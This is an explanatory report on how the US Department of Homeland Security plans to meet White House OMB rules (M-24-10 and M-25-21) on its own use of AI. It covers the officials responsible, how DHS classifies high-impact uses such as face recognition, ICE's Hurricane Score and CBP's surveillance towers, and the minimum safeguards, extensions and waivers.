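# How the Department of Homeland Security plans to meet White House rules on its own use of AI

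## What the White House required and who is responsible at DHS

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) polices the US border, enforces immigration law, screens air passengers and responds to disasters. Its officers use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, translate conversations, search social media and estimate whether someone released from immigration detention will stop checking in. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), written by the official then in charge of these uses, reports that DHS counted 158 active uses of AI in December 2024, some of them not yet deployed. Federal rules call each one a use case, meaning a specific application of AI to one agency task.

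The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies are managed. Under the Biden administration, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. DHS responded to each memorandum with a compliance plan, a public document explaining how it would meet the requirements.

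### The memoranda and the law behind them

An OMB memorandum carries the president's authority over departments whose heads the president can dismiss. OMB also has statutory authority on AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and required agencies to publish plans for following it. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, requires agencies to publish a list of their AI use cases, called an AI use case inventory, and update it at least once a year.

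OMB can rewrite the safeguards for risky AI by issuing a new memorandum, as it did in 2025, but it can't abolish the plans or the inventory that way because Congress ordered them.

M-25-21, which OMB titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs agencies' own conduct and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A traveler misidentified by a face-matching system would have to sue under some other law. OMB is the main enforcer. It collects agencies' plans and can ask them to account for their safeguards.

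M-24-10 carried out an executive order on AI that President Biden signed. It put AI that could seriously affect people into two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and required extra safeguards for both, such as testing and monitoring. OMB calls these safeguards minimum practices. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply them or stop using the AI, unless OMB granted an extension.

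President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025 and on January 23 signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. OMB replaced M-24-10 about ten weeks after the repeal. The new memo merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB now puts more emphasis on speed, telling agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks. But it kept the core of M-24-10, and an agency must still stop any high-impact use that it cannot bring into compliance.

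| Date | What happened or fell due |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10 |
| September 24, 2024 | First compliance plans |
| October 15, 2024 | Last day for agencies to ask OMB for an extension |
| December 1, 2024 | Safeguards for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| December 16, 2024 | Updated use case inventories |
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's AI order |
| April 3, 2025 | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 |
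| June 2, 2025 | Each agency keeps or names a Chief AI Officer |
| July 2, 2025 | Large agencies convene an AI governance board |
| September 30, 2025 | New compliance plans and AI strategies |
| December 29, 2025 | Updated internal policies, including one on generative AI |
| April 3, 2026 | Documented safeguards for high-impact AI, a deadline DHS did not meet in full |

### What DHS put in its plans

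OMB requires each agency to publish either a plan for achieving consistency with the memorandum or a written statement that it does not use, or expect to use, AI covered by the memorandum. The plan must also cover how the agency will update its own AI principles and guidelines. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* reported that agencies' first plans described how they would revise internal policies, gather information for the inventory, remove barriers to responsible use and decide which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies must publish new plans every two years until 2036, and also within 180 days of any update to the memorandum. Unless an update requires one sooner, DHS's next plan is due in September 2027.

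M-25-21 also requires DHS and the other large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, roughly two dozen in all, to publish a separate AI strategy. The first strategies under OMB's AI memoranda were due in September 2025. An agency uses the compliance plan to explain how it will follow the rules and the strategy to explain how it will expand and improve its use of AI. The strategy must name the current and planned use cases that matter most to the agency's mission. It must also assess the agency's "AI maturity" (its capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly) and plan improvements in computing infrastructure, data, research, risk management, hiring, training and investment tracking. In practice, the two documents overlap a good deal.

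The account of DHS's own plans and strategy that follows is second-hand. It rests on Hysen and on press and trade coverage.

That coverage describes little of the September 2024 plan. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* noted that the plan contained significant language on biometrics, as expected for a department that holds the federal government's largest store of biometric data. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), which compared the first plans with their successors, reported that the 2024 plan listed no barriers to the use of AI and promised a framework for managing AI risk. Hysen adds that, around the same time, DHS committed to meeting the higher standard where its internal policies and M-24-10 differed.

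By September 2025 DHS had produced the promised risk framework, and it now named barriers in IT infrastructure and data. The change probably reflects greater candor more than new trouble, since other agencies had complained of the same two things a year earlier. On infrastructure, DHS said it would consolidate its IT tools across the department and move to "continuous authorization", FedScoop reported. A federal computer system needs formal security approval before it can operate. Under continuous authorization, officials monitor the system all the time and keep its approval current as it changes, rather than reviewing the approval at intervals as in the older model. This appeals to AI developers because it is faster. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), a summary by an employment law firm, says the DHS strategy also aims to give developers access to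 existing systems that are already secure. It also mentions gateways, shared entry points through which software in different parts of the department can call on AI services.

The fullest description of the strategy comes from a company with something to sell. Kiteworks' *DHS AI Strategy Unveiled* is a marketing post for a product that, the company argues, already does what DHS wants. On its telling, the strategy would:

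- route AI services for the whole department through one central gateway;
- set common standards for data quality, record where data comes from, and ease data sharing between parts of the department;
- tie spending on AI to measurable results for the mission.

The first item fits the law firm's summary, and the second fits FedScoop's report of a focus on data governance. The vendor's stronger claim that the strategy "mandates" a particular architecture is less trustworthy.

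None of these accounts gives a date for the commitments, and DHS has a poor record with undated ones. In early 2025 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that DHS had not met some of the goals in its 2020 AI strategy. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) and Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* both report that this was because nobody had written an implementation plan. The Inspector General also found that DHS had no adequate way to monitor whether its AI met privacy and civil rights requirements, and blamed a shortage of resources.

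### Who answers for AI inside DHS

Each DHS component, meaning an agency or office within the department such as Customs and Border Protection (CBP) or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has a senior official responsible for AI. Hysen writes that during the 2024 review, these officials went through every use case with lawyers and subject experts and made an initial judgment on whether it needed safeguards. At headquarters, the Office of the Chief Information Officer, the Chief Privacy Officer and the Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties then reviewed each case. The Chief AI Officer, the senior official who oversees an agency's AI use and who alone may waive a minimum practice, made the final decision.

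That officer was Eric Hysen, who became the department's first Chief AI Officer in September 2023 while remaining Chief Information Officer (CIO), according to Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023). Hysen therefore made the final decision and also ran one of the three headquarters offices that reviewed it beforehand, so the independent reviews came from the other two, the privacy and civil rights offices.

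M-25-21 allows one person to hold both posts if they have significant expertise in AI. It also requires the Chief AI Officer to promote AI adoption across the agency, which can conflict with the officer's other duties to maintain the inventory, track high-impact uses and oversee compliance with the safeguards.

Some decisions have moved down the hierarchy. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risks of a use case. In 2024, Hysen personally decided which uses of a type OMB presumed to be risky could be exempt from the safeguards. Under M-25-21, another suitable official may make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision, but still cannot delegate the power to waive a safeguard to anyone lower.

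The 2025 compliance plan named Antoine McCord, CIO since March of that year, as Chief AI Officer. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency*, reported that McCord also headed the Office of Biometrics and Identity Management and served as acting chief information security officer. If McCord kept the AI post throughout, one person held all four jobs and enforced safeguards on biometric AI while running the department's biometrics office. Face recognition and face capture accounted for 14 of the 29 rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI uses that DHS had deployed in December 2024.

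McCord has since left DHS. *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that McCord had returned to Anduril, a defense technology company and former employer. DHS appointed Kyle Schutt acting CIO in August, according to *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer* (Jamison, 2026). It is unclear whether Schutt is also Chief AI Officer. Coverage of the appointment does not mention the AI post, AI.gov no longer lists agencies' Chief AI Officers, and M-25-21 requires agencies to tell OMB of a change within 30 days but does not mention telling the public.

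Schutt came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites ProPublica's report that he was partly responsible for closing the DHS civil rights office. That office had examined every use case in 2024 alongside the privacy staff.

The AI Governance Board, made up of senior DHS officials, sits above the individual officials and coordinates the department's use of AI. OMB requires the chair to be at the level of Deputy Secretary, the second-highest post in a department, and makes the Chief AI Officer vice-chair. Its members must represent IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Officials from procurement, personnel and the programs that use AI join when their subjects come up, and the board may consult outside experts. DHS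 had such a board before M-25-21. In early 2024, that board directed the department to disclose as many use cases as possible, including sensitive ones that DHS had previously kept off the inventory. The names of the current chair and the Chief AI Officer are both hard to find.

The similarly named AI Safety and Security Board was an outside group that advised on AI in critical infrastructure. It did not review or approve DHS's own AI use cases. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary under Biden, appointed civil rights leaders and others to the board.

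DHS also has an internal rulebook, Directive 139-08, which goes further than OMB's rules in places. The first version, from January 2025, forbade staff to use AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action or a denial of benefits, and banned unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance, as FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported. A revision took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found that it mostly matches the old text but adds a clause letting the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule hardly counts as a prohibition if the department can waive it for itself.

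A waiver under the clause must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so on its face it cannot excuse DHS from M-25-21. But it could remove protections that DHS added on its own initiative. Bowman pointed out that such a waiver needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires. The revision also narrowed the Chief Privacy Officer's task, from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them. The new wording gives the officer less ground to object to a lawful system that erodes privacy.

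### What falls outside the rules

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in a national security system, which is broadly a computer system for intelligence, military command or similar work. Intelligence agencies are partly exempt. They do not have to apply the safeguards or publish an inventory, though OMB encourages them to adopt the safeguards. At DHS, the partial exemption covers the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the intelligence arm of the Coast Guard. In 2024, a separate presidential memorandum on AI and national security governed both AI in national security systems and AI used by intelligence agencies, so Hysen left both out of the public inventory.

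Basic research is also exempt unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for the agency, and so is testing a company's AI because the company is under investigation. Ordinary commercial products that include some AI, such as an email system with a spam filter, do not need their own inventory entries.

M-25-21 has no general exemption for law enforcement. It applies to an ICE tool for finding a person to arrest and to a CBP camera that matches faces at a port of entry, unless the tool or camera is part of a national security system.

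## How DHS decides which AI uses need safeguards

To determine whether OMB's minimum practices apply to a use case, DHS officials must answer up to three questions: whether the system is AI, whether it falls under OMB's list of uses presumed to be risky, and whether its output weighs enough in a decision that seriously affects someone. A use on the list is covered by default, and an official who wants to exempt it must give the reason in writing. A use that isn't on the list is still covered if it meets the general definition.

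### What counts as AI

Both memoranda take their broad definition of AI from the defense authorization act for 2019. It covers every kind of machine learning, and OMB added that no system is too simple to qualify. But OMB excluded software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and that exclusion settled one of the most contested cases at DHS.

ICE uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment after it arrests someone for an immigration violation. The software draws on the person's record, including criminal history, ties to the community and special vulnerabilities, and estimates whether they would endanger the public or flee. It recommends an outcome for certain detention decisions. An ICE officer makes the decision, and a supervisor reviews it. Staff used to do the same assessment on paper forms. Hysen concluded that the tool is not AI because it only automates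 ICE's existing rules and does not learn from data. DHS therefore left it off the inventory.

This is a fair reading of OMB's text, but it has an odd consequence. If ICE replaced the rules with a small trained model that made the same recommendations, the tool would fall into a category OMB presumes to be risky, even though the person in detention would notice no difference. Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 had asked OMB to name automated decision systems in the definition. OMB declined, explaining in its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that such systems do not always rely on AI and that it wanted to keep the definition Congress had chosen. The Risk Classification Assessment is still subject to DHS's general policies on IT risk, privacy and civil rights.

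DHS has also included entries in its AI inventory that were not AI. GAO (2024), the audit office that works for Congress, found that the department did not verify whether entries were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries it checked was not. Hysen's review later that year removed such entries and marked which uses had funding and approval and which were only ideas.

### The types of use that OMB presumes to be risky

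M-25-21 has 15 presumed categories. Several could have been written with DHS in mind:

- in law enforcement, biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals, identifying suspects, monitoring social media, and tracking people or private vehicles;
- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, including for asylum and detention;
- biometric searches that compare one person with many in public places;
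- translation, when the conversation directly informs an agency decision;
- hiring, firing and other decisions about federal employees.

M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had a longer list. It also included forecasting individuals' migration and detecting emotion or deception, which M-25-21 does not mention. However, M-24-10 presumed live translation to be risky only when no competent interpreter was present. OMB has dropped that condition, so the newer list covers more uses of translation.

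OMB told commenters that it chose a rebuttable presumption over a fixed list because an AI system's risk depends heavily on context and no list could cover everything the government does. It also rejected risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act.

OMB has tightened the wording that determines which AI uses fall under the presumption. The draft of M-24-10 applied it to AI that would "meaningfully influence" a listed activity, but the final version said "significantly influence", according to *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), a briefing from the Security Industry Association, a trade group. M-25-21 goes further and refers to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision in a listed category. Read literally, this is nearly circular, because a use would have to meet most of the definition before OMB presumed that it met the definition.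 Agencies do not seem to read it that way. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, tells agencies to treat any use in a presumed category as high-impact unless they determine otherwise, and DHS's inventory takes the same approach.

### Who can set the presumption aside

A determination is a decision that a use in a presumed category does not meet the definition. In 2024, Hysen made 27 determinations after the component and headquarters reviews. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a critique from early 2025, the department first presumed that all AI related to immigration was rights-impacting, then removed that label from many uses after applying the principal-basis test.

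OMB has since loosened the procedure.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes a determination | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate it | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| What the official must produce | A risk assessment of the specific system and its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB receives it | Within 30 days | On request |
| What the public receives | A summary and justification | A summary and justification |

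The entry "on request" comes from the body of M-25-21, which doesn't quite match the schedule at the end of the memo. The schedule lists determinations among the things agencies must report to OMB directly.

DHS's 2025 compliance plan described the department's method as a "risk-based and mission-essential approach" tailored to context, FedScoop reported. Other departments were more concrete. The Department of Energy wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact, and the Department of Transportation has a committee that advises on each case.

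### When an output is a principal basis

Under M-24-10, AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization, and the decision seriously affected their rights, opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output directly produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 combines these categories into one. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for what an agency decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on much the same things, except the environment.

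Neither memo explains what makes a basis "principal". Just Security argued that the phrase "a principal basis", rather than "the principal basis", means a decision can have several, so an AI output need only be an important factor, not the main one. That seems right as a matter of English. Officials must still judge how important an output has to be, and three DHS cases show how much those judgments can differ.

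U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) uses AI to check whether photos uploaded with online work permit applications are good enough to print on the card. If a photo isn't, the AI alerts the applicant, who can upload a better one or ignore the warning. This use fell under a category presumed to be rights-impacting in M-24-10, access to immigration services through biometrics. But the alert has no effect on whether USCIS approves the application, and Hysen determined that the photo checker was not rights-impacting.

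CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers are a harder case. They stand along the border and use sensors to detect people, animals and vehicles. The AI distinguishes human beings from objects of a similar shape, and agents review every image alert before deciding what to do. Monitoring people's physical location for law enforcement was presumed to affect rights, but Hysen determined that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights. Hysen said that assessment would change if a model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts sent agents out with no human review. Hysen still told CBP to meet the minimum practices by February 1, 2025, because the towers had attracted so much public interest.

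This was a sensible compromise, but it rested on one official's discretion. Nothing in the determination itself obliged CBP to keep up the safeguards.

The third, newer case is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the data company Palantir. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE's deportation officers use ELITE's generative AI to pull information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. In January 2026 DHS listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, saying its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring to see".

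Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* makes ELITE sound far more consequential. It described the tool as a way to identify "targets" and direct enforcement, and said that it uses confidence scores and tends to send officers to neighborhoods rather than particular addresses.

Both descriptions could be accurate. OMB's rules apply only to the part of a system that relies on AI, so DHS may have classified the feature that extracts addresses without considering the mapping and scoring. That would be permissible if the rest of ELITE involves no AI. But the extracted address matters when officers use it to decide which door to knock on. If the AI reads an old address off a warrant, officers could go to the home of whoever lives there now. DHS's explanation describes the format of the output but says little about how officers use it, which is what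 matters under the principal-basis test.

### Whether human review settles the matter

DHS gave a similar reason for most of the uses it exempted in January 2026, saying that the technology supports a decision but is not a principal basis for it. Critics reply that a person who reviews an output has already been influenced by it.

M-25-21 partly supports each side. OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a use is not exempt simply because a person makes the final decision. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. OMB also notes that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but that passage describes risk in general and does not set the threshold for safeguards.

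*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes the fullest case against DHS. Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, argues that an AI system has already selected what to include, what to ignore and how to present it by the time an officer reads the result. Froude says the officer can't unsee that result and often can't check it properly. OMB acknowledged a version of this problem in its earlier memo, M-24-10, which defined "automation bias" as people's tendency to give automated suggestions too much weight and overlook evidence against them, but M-25-21 has no such definition.

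This argument is too broad to be a general rule. If every output a person reads counted as a principal basis for what they do next, almost any AI used near an important decision would need the full safeguards, and OMB's footnote would have nothing left to apply to. Outputs influence decisions to different degrees, and OMB does not require the full safeguards for every degree of influence.

Froude is more persuasive on the towers. DHS wrote in the updated inventory it posted in July 2026 that "the AI merely alerts" agents to an item it was trained to detect. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Just Security had similarly argued a year earlier that the system's purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents finding and detaining people.

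Human review also catches only false alarms here. An agent who looks at the picture can reject a cactus that the system labeled as a person, but the agent never sees pictures of people the system failed to detect. For someone lost in the desert, a missed detection may matter more than a false alarm.

DHS has not applied its argument consistently either. Hysen ruled that ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated the chance that someone released from detention would stop complying, was rights-impacting even though officers treated it as one factor among many. By that standard, a tower alert is arguably a principal basis too, since an agent might never have looked without it. In the 2024 inventory, DHS also classed a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing as not rights-impacting, partly because staff would not rely on it alone for vital material. By July 2026, DHS had listed what appears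 to be the same tool as high-impact.

Neither side has worked out how to treat decisions that draw on many inputs. CBP's Automated Targeting System screens travelers using a range of data and analytic methods, and officers combine its results with other information. Just Security observed that it may be impossible to say how much any single output contributed to the decision. Because OMB's test applies to one output at a time, an agency could split a consequential judgment among ten tools, find that none of them was a principal basis for it, and apply the safeguards to none.

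Evidence of how agents and officers use these tools would help more than further argument over wording. DHS's description of the tools as mere support is much more believable if agents reject a large share of tower alerts, or if ICE officers regularly check ELITE's addresses against the original records and find mistakes. It is less believable if officers nearly always accept the output.

### How many uses get the safeguards

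DHS applied the safeguards to about a quarter of its active uses under both memoranda. The share that it exempted by determination grew.

| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or high-impact | 39 (25%) | 51 (25%) |
| In a presumed category but determined not to qualify | 27 (17%) | 46 (22%) |
| All others | 92 (58%) | 108 (53%) |

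The 2024 figures come from Hysen, and the 2026 figures come from FedScoop's count of the inventory. The 205 is the sum of FedScoop's three groups, and the 92 is what remains if all 27 exempted uses were active. For every ten uses under safeguards, DHS exempted about seven in 2024 and about nine in 2026.

The rise is hard to interpret because the two inventories use different definitions and different lists of uses presumed to need safeguards. Some uses could change groups without any change in the technology or in how officers used it. Different officials also made the decisions. What counts as a single entry is partly a matter of judgment, and in 2024 the department's cybersecurity agency merged two similar tools for spotting threats into one entry. The 2024 total also grew because DHS had begun to disclose sensitive uses that it previously withheld. Analyses also differ in the totals they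 use to calculate percentages. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the Washington think tank New America, includes new and retired projects in the total for its 2024 percentages.

The mix of work has probably changed too. ICE added 25 uses between July 2025 and January 2026, including tools for processing tips and for reviewing data from mobile phones. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that 35 of the law enforcement uses were high-impact, which would be about two-thirds of the high-impact total. Nextgov also counted 70 law enforcement uses in the 2024 inventory, but it had to categorize them itself because DHS organized its topics differently that year.

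These numbers are therefore not enough to tell whether DHS became more lenient. But determinations matter a great deal, because by January 2026 DHS was using them to exempt nearly as many AI uses as it was putting under safeguards. Many of the exempted uses belonged to CBP and ICE.

DHS changed several classifications again in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described two uses that moved from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be, including CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity. CBP gave no reason for the downgrade and deleted what it had published about the safeguards. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each determination as far as law and policy allow, so CBP appears to have broken the rule unless law or policy prevented it from explaining. Bowman, of the Center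 for Democracy & Technology, called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set".

The other was the Consular Consolidated Database, which USCIS officers use, with face recognition, to look for fraud when they screen visa applications. Here DHS did give a reason that outsiders can examine. It said the tool works as an advanced search function and its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Whether that holds depends on what officers do with the results. If a search returns a matching face under a different name, the match could easily become the main reason to suspect fraud.

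The only use that DHS moved up to high-impact was the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live on June 11. DHS did not explain that change either, but it published information about the tool's safeguards. Bowman took the upgrade as a sign that reclassification can work.

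## How an AI use is made compliant, excused or stopped

Once DHS classifies a use as high-impact, it must apply seven minimum practices or stop using the AI. M-25-21 allows two exceptions. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, and a small pilot can go ahead without the full set. Under M-24-10, an agency could also ask OMB for more time, and DHS did so for five tools in 2024.

### The seven minimum practices

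OMB requires an agency to test a high-impact use before deploying it, under conditions that reflect expected real use, and to write a plan for reducing the risks. If the vendor keeps its model and data private, the agency can send queries to the system and study the answers. It can also give the vendor test data and collect the results, though the vendor is then testing its own product.

The second practice, the AI impact assessment, produces the main document. The agency explains what the AI is for and what benefit it expects compared with how staff do the job now. It also describes the data, including any information about legally protected characteristics such as race or age. It then lists the likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the steps planned to reduce harm, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system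 reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who then signs the assessment.

M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate for AI systems. An official who signs despite the reviewer's objections has still completed the assessment, although OMB also tells agencies to stop using any AI whose risks they cannot properly reduce.

The other five practices apply mainly while the AI is in use:

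- **Monitoring.** The agency tests the system and has people review it periodically, where feasible, for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
- **Training.** Operators learn how to interpret and act on the output of the particular system they use.
- **Human oversight.** The agency provides oversight suited to a high-impact use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
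- **Appeals.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve.
- **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the use, where appropriate, and the agency takes the comments into account.

Phrases like "when appropriate" give officials considerable discretion. For the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, DHS listed an appeal process as not applicable, FedScoop reported. Bowman objected that the screening tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling. An agency that decides a practice isn't appropriate can omit it without a waiver, which it would have to report to OMB. The inventory entry will still show the omission.

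### What OMB removed or softened

M-24-10 set nine practices for all rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. There are now seven, partly because some practices were merged. Independent evaluation, for instance, is now part of the impact assessment. Other changes altered what agencies have to do.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Test whether performance differs significantly between demographic groups, and check for data that could stand in for race, age and so on | Describe any data on protected groups and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination |
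| Notice | Tell people when use of the AI leads to a decision against them | No requirement |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Review | Human review at least once a year, with new real-world tests | Periodic review and testing, where feasible |
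| Benefits and risks | Do not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | A named official accepts the risk |

Discrimination law still binds DHS, and monitoring under M-25-21 is supposed to detect possible violations. But OMB previously told agencies how to look for discrimination, and to stop using an AI system for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of discrimination. An agency can now comply with M-25-21 without comparing error rates between groups.

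The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, because someone who doesn't know that software contributed to a decision has little reason to challenge the software's output. M-24-10 required the notice to explain any right to appeal and how to contact the agency. In a March 2025 letter, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union asked OMB to keep notice to "negatively affected individuals" (ACLU, 2025). OMB left the requirement out of M-25-21, which it issued the following month.

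The old protections had exceptions that weakened them for a law enforcement department. Agencies could delay notice during an active investigation, and they did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely in criminal investigations or to detect fraud. The change matters more in DHS's civil work, such as deciding applications for immigration benefits.

Consultation is now largely voluntary, and a comment form would arguably be enough. To help meet the older requirement, Hysen promised meetings with civil society groups at least every quarter, and DHS had shown some of them how it tests face recognition at its Maryland laboratory.

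In M-25-21, OMB did widen one protection by extending the appeal process, with the qualifier, to every high-impact use. M-24-10 had required that process only for rights-impacting AI.

### How the Hurricane Score passed its review

ICE's Hurricane Score shows what the older practices could achieve. ICE first deployed it in February 2019, according to FedScoop, for people in Alternatives to Detention, a program that releases people from custody on condition that they check in through monitoring technology. The software rated each person's risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. It was trained on earlier cases and used factors such as how many times the person had violated the program's terms, how long they had been in it and whether they had a travel document. A high score meant more intensive case management and potentially more surveillance, Just Security noted.

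Hysen classed the score as rights-impacting because it informed officers' decisions, even though it did not recommend detention or deportation. ICE then had until December 1, 2024 to meet the minimum practices or shut the score down.

The department's reviewers examined the tool's purpose, data, test results and user training. They found that ICE was not sufficiently testing the output for bias, more than five years after the tool went into service. Hysen's staff and ICE then compared scores with actual outcomes and found no meaningful difference in the tool's accuracy for people of different ages, genders and nations of origin. Hysen concluded that the score "does not exhibit demographic bias" and that it complied with M-24-10, and ICE agreed to keep running the tests.

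So the review led ICE to do something useful that it had not been doing. The result is harder to judge, because Hysen gave no error rates and did not say how large a difference would have counted as meaningful. Equal accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. If a model is right about 80% of people from each of two countries, but its mistakes are mostly scores that are too high for one group and too low for the other, the first group would get more unnecessary surveillance. Comparing each type of error separately would reveal this, but Hysen did not say whether the team did so.

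Just Security raised a different problem. DHS's inventory listed two risks: high scores for people who were unlikely to abscond, and training data that did not represent the people being scored. It said only that ICE would find and fix such problems through "error analysis" and performance monitoring. Hysen's fuller explanation addressed bias between groups but not the other risks, and a tool without such bias can still be unreliable for everyone.

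ICE retired the Hurricane Score at some point between January and July 2026. DHS's reason is not known. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, speculated to FedScoop that the tool had not helped ICE as the agency intended. The deadline for M-25-21's practices fell within that period, but nothing public shows that the tool failed to meet them.

### The 29 deployed uses and the five extensions

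Hysen reported that 24 of DHS's 29 deployed rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses complied by December 16, 2024. DHS had already approved 14 of them, all face recognition and face capture uses, under a 2023 directive that requires testing to national and international standards and forbids using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. The directive also lets US citizens opt out in certain situations outside law enforcement. Hysen's team checked these earlier approvals against M-24-10 rather than restarting the reviews. The other ten uses, including the Hurricane Score, went through a new department-wide review.

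The remaining five could not meet the requirements in time, and Hysen obtained extensions from OMB. CBP used four of them:

- **CBP Translate** helps officers in informal conversations with people who speak other languages. CBP does not use it for formal interviews.
- **Babel** searches social media and other public sources for information on people whom officers have already singled out.
- **Fivecast ONYX** does similar work, and Just Security reported that it also analyzes connections between people and produces risk assessments.
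- **Passive Body Scanner** looks for weapons and other objects hidden on pedestrians at CBP facilities. What it detects can lead to a pat-down.

The fifth was the Video Analysis Tool at Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of ICE. It picks out faces in video evidence, and investigators can then compare those faces with federal databases. Hysen said that DHS does not use it for immigration enforcement.

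Hysen explained all five by saying that DHS still needed information from vendors about where their data came from, how they had trained the models, how accurate the models were and how to monitor them. This reason is believable but uncomfortable, because DHS was already using the tools on people. Just Security complained that the inventory contained little explanation of the delays and none of why each tool was too important to switch off in the meantime. The inventory also contained no information about the risks of Babel and Fivecast ONYX during their extensions.

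OMB allowed nonrenewable extensions of up to one year. To get one, an agency had to explain why it could not comply, what it was doing to limit the risks and how it would eventually implement every practice. DHS's five extensions ran until December 1, 2025, though Hysen expected to finish much sooner.

DHS planned to drop Fivecast ONYX during 2025 because of budget constraints. It is unclear whether or when the other four came into compliance. Before the extensions ran out, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, under which agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the new practices. Any of the four that counted as high-impact therefore had about four months longer than OMB had originally granted. M-25-21 has no provision for extensions, so an agency could not use it to ask for more time after that date.

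### When the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice

OMB permits a waiver if applying the practice would do more to endanger safety or rights than to protect them. It also permits one if compliance would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The Chief AI Officer must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of the specific system and how the agency uses it. A waiver can cover one or more practices.

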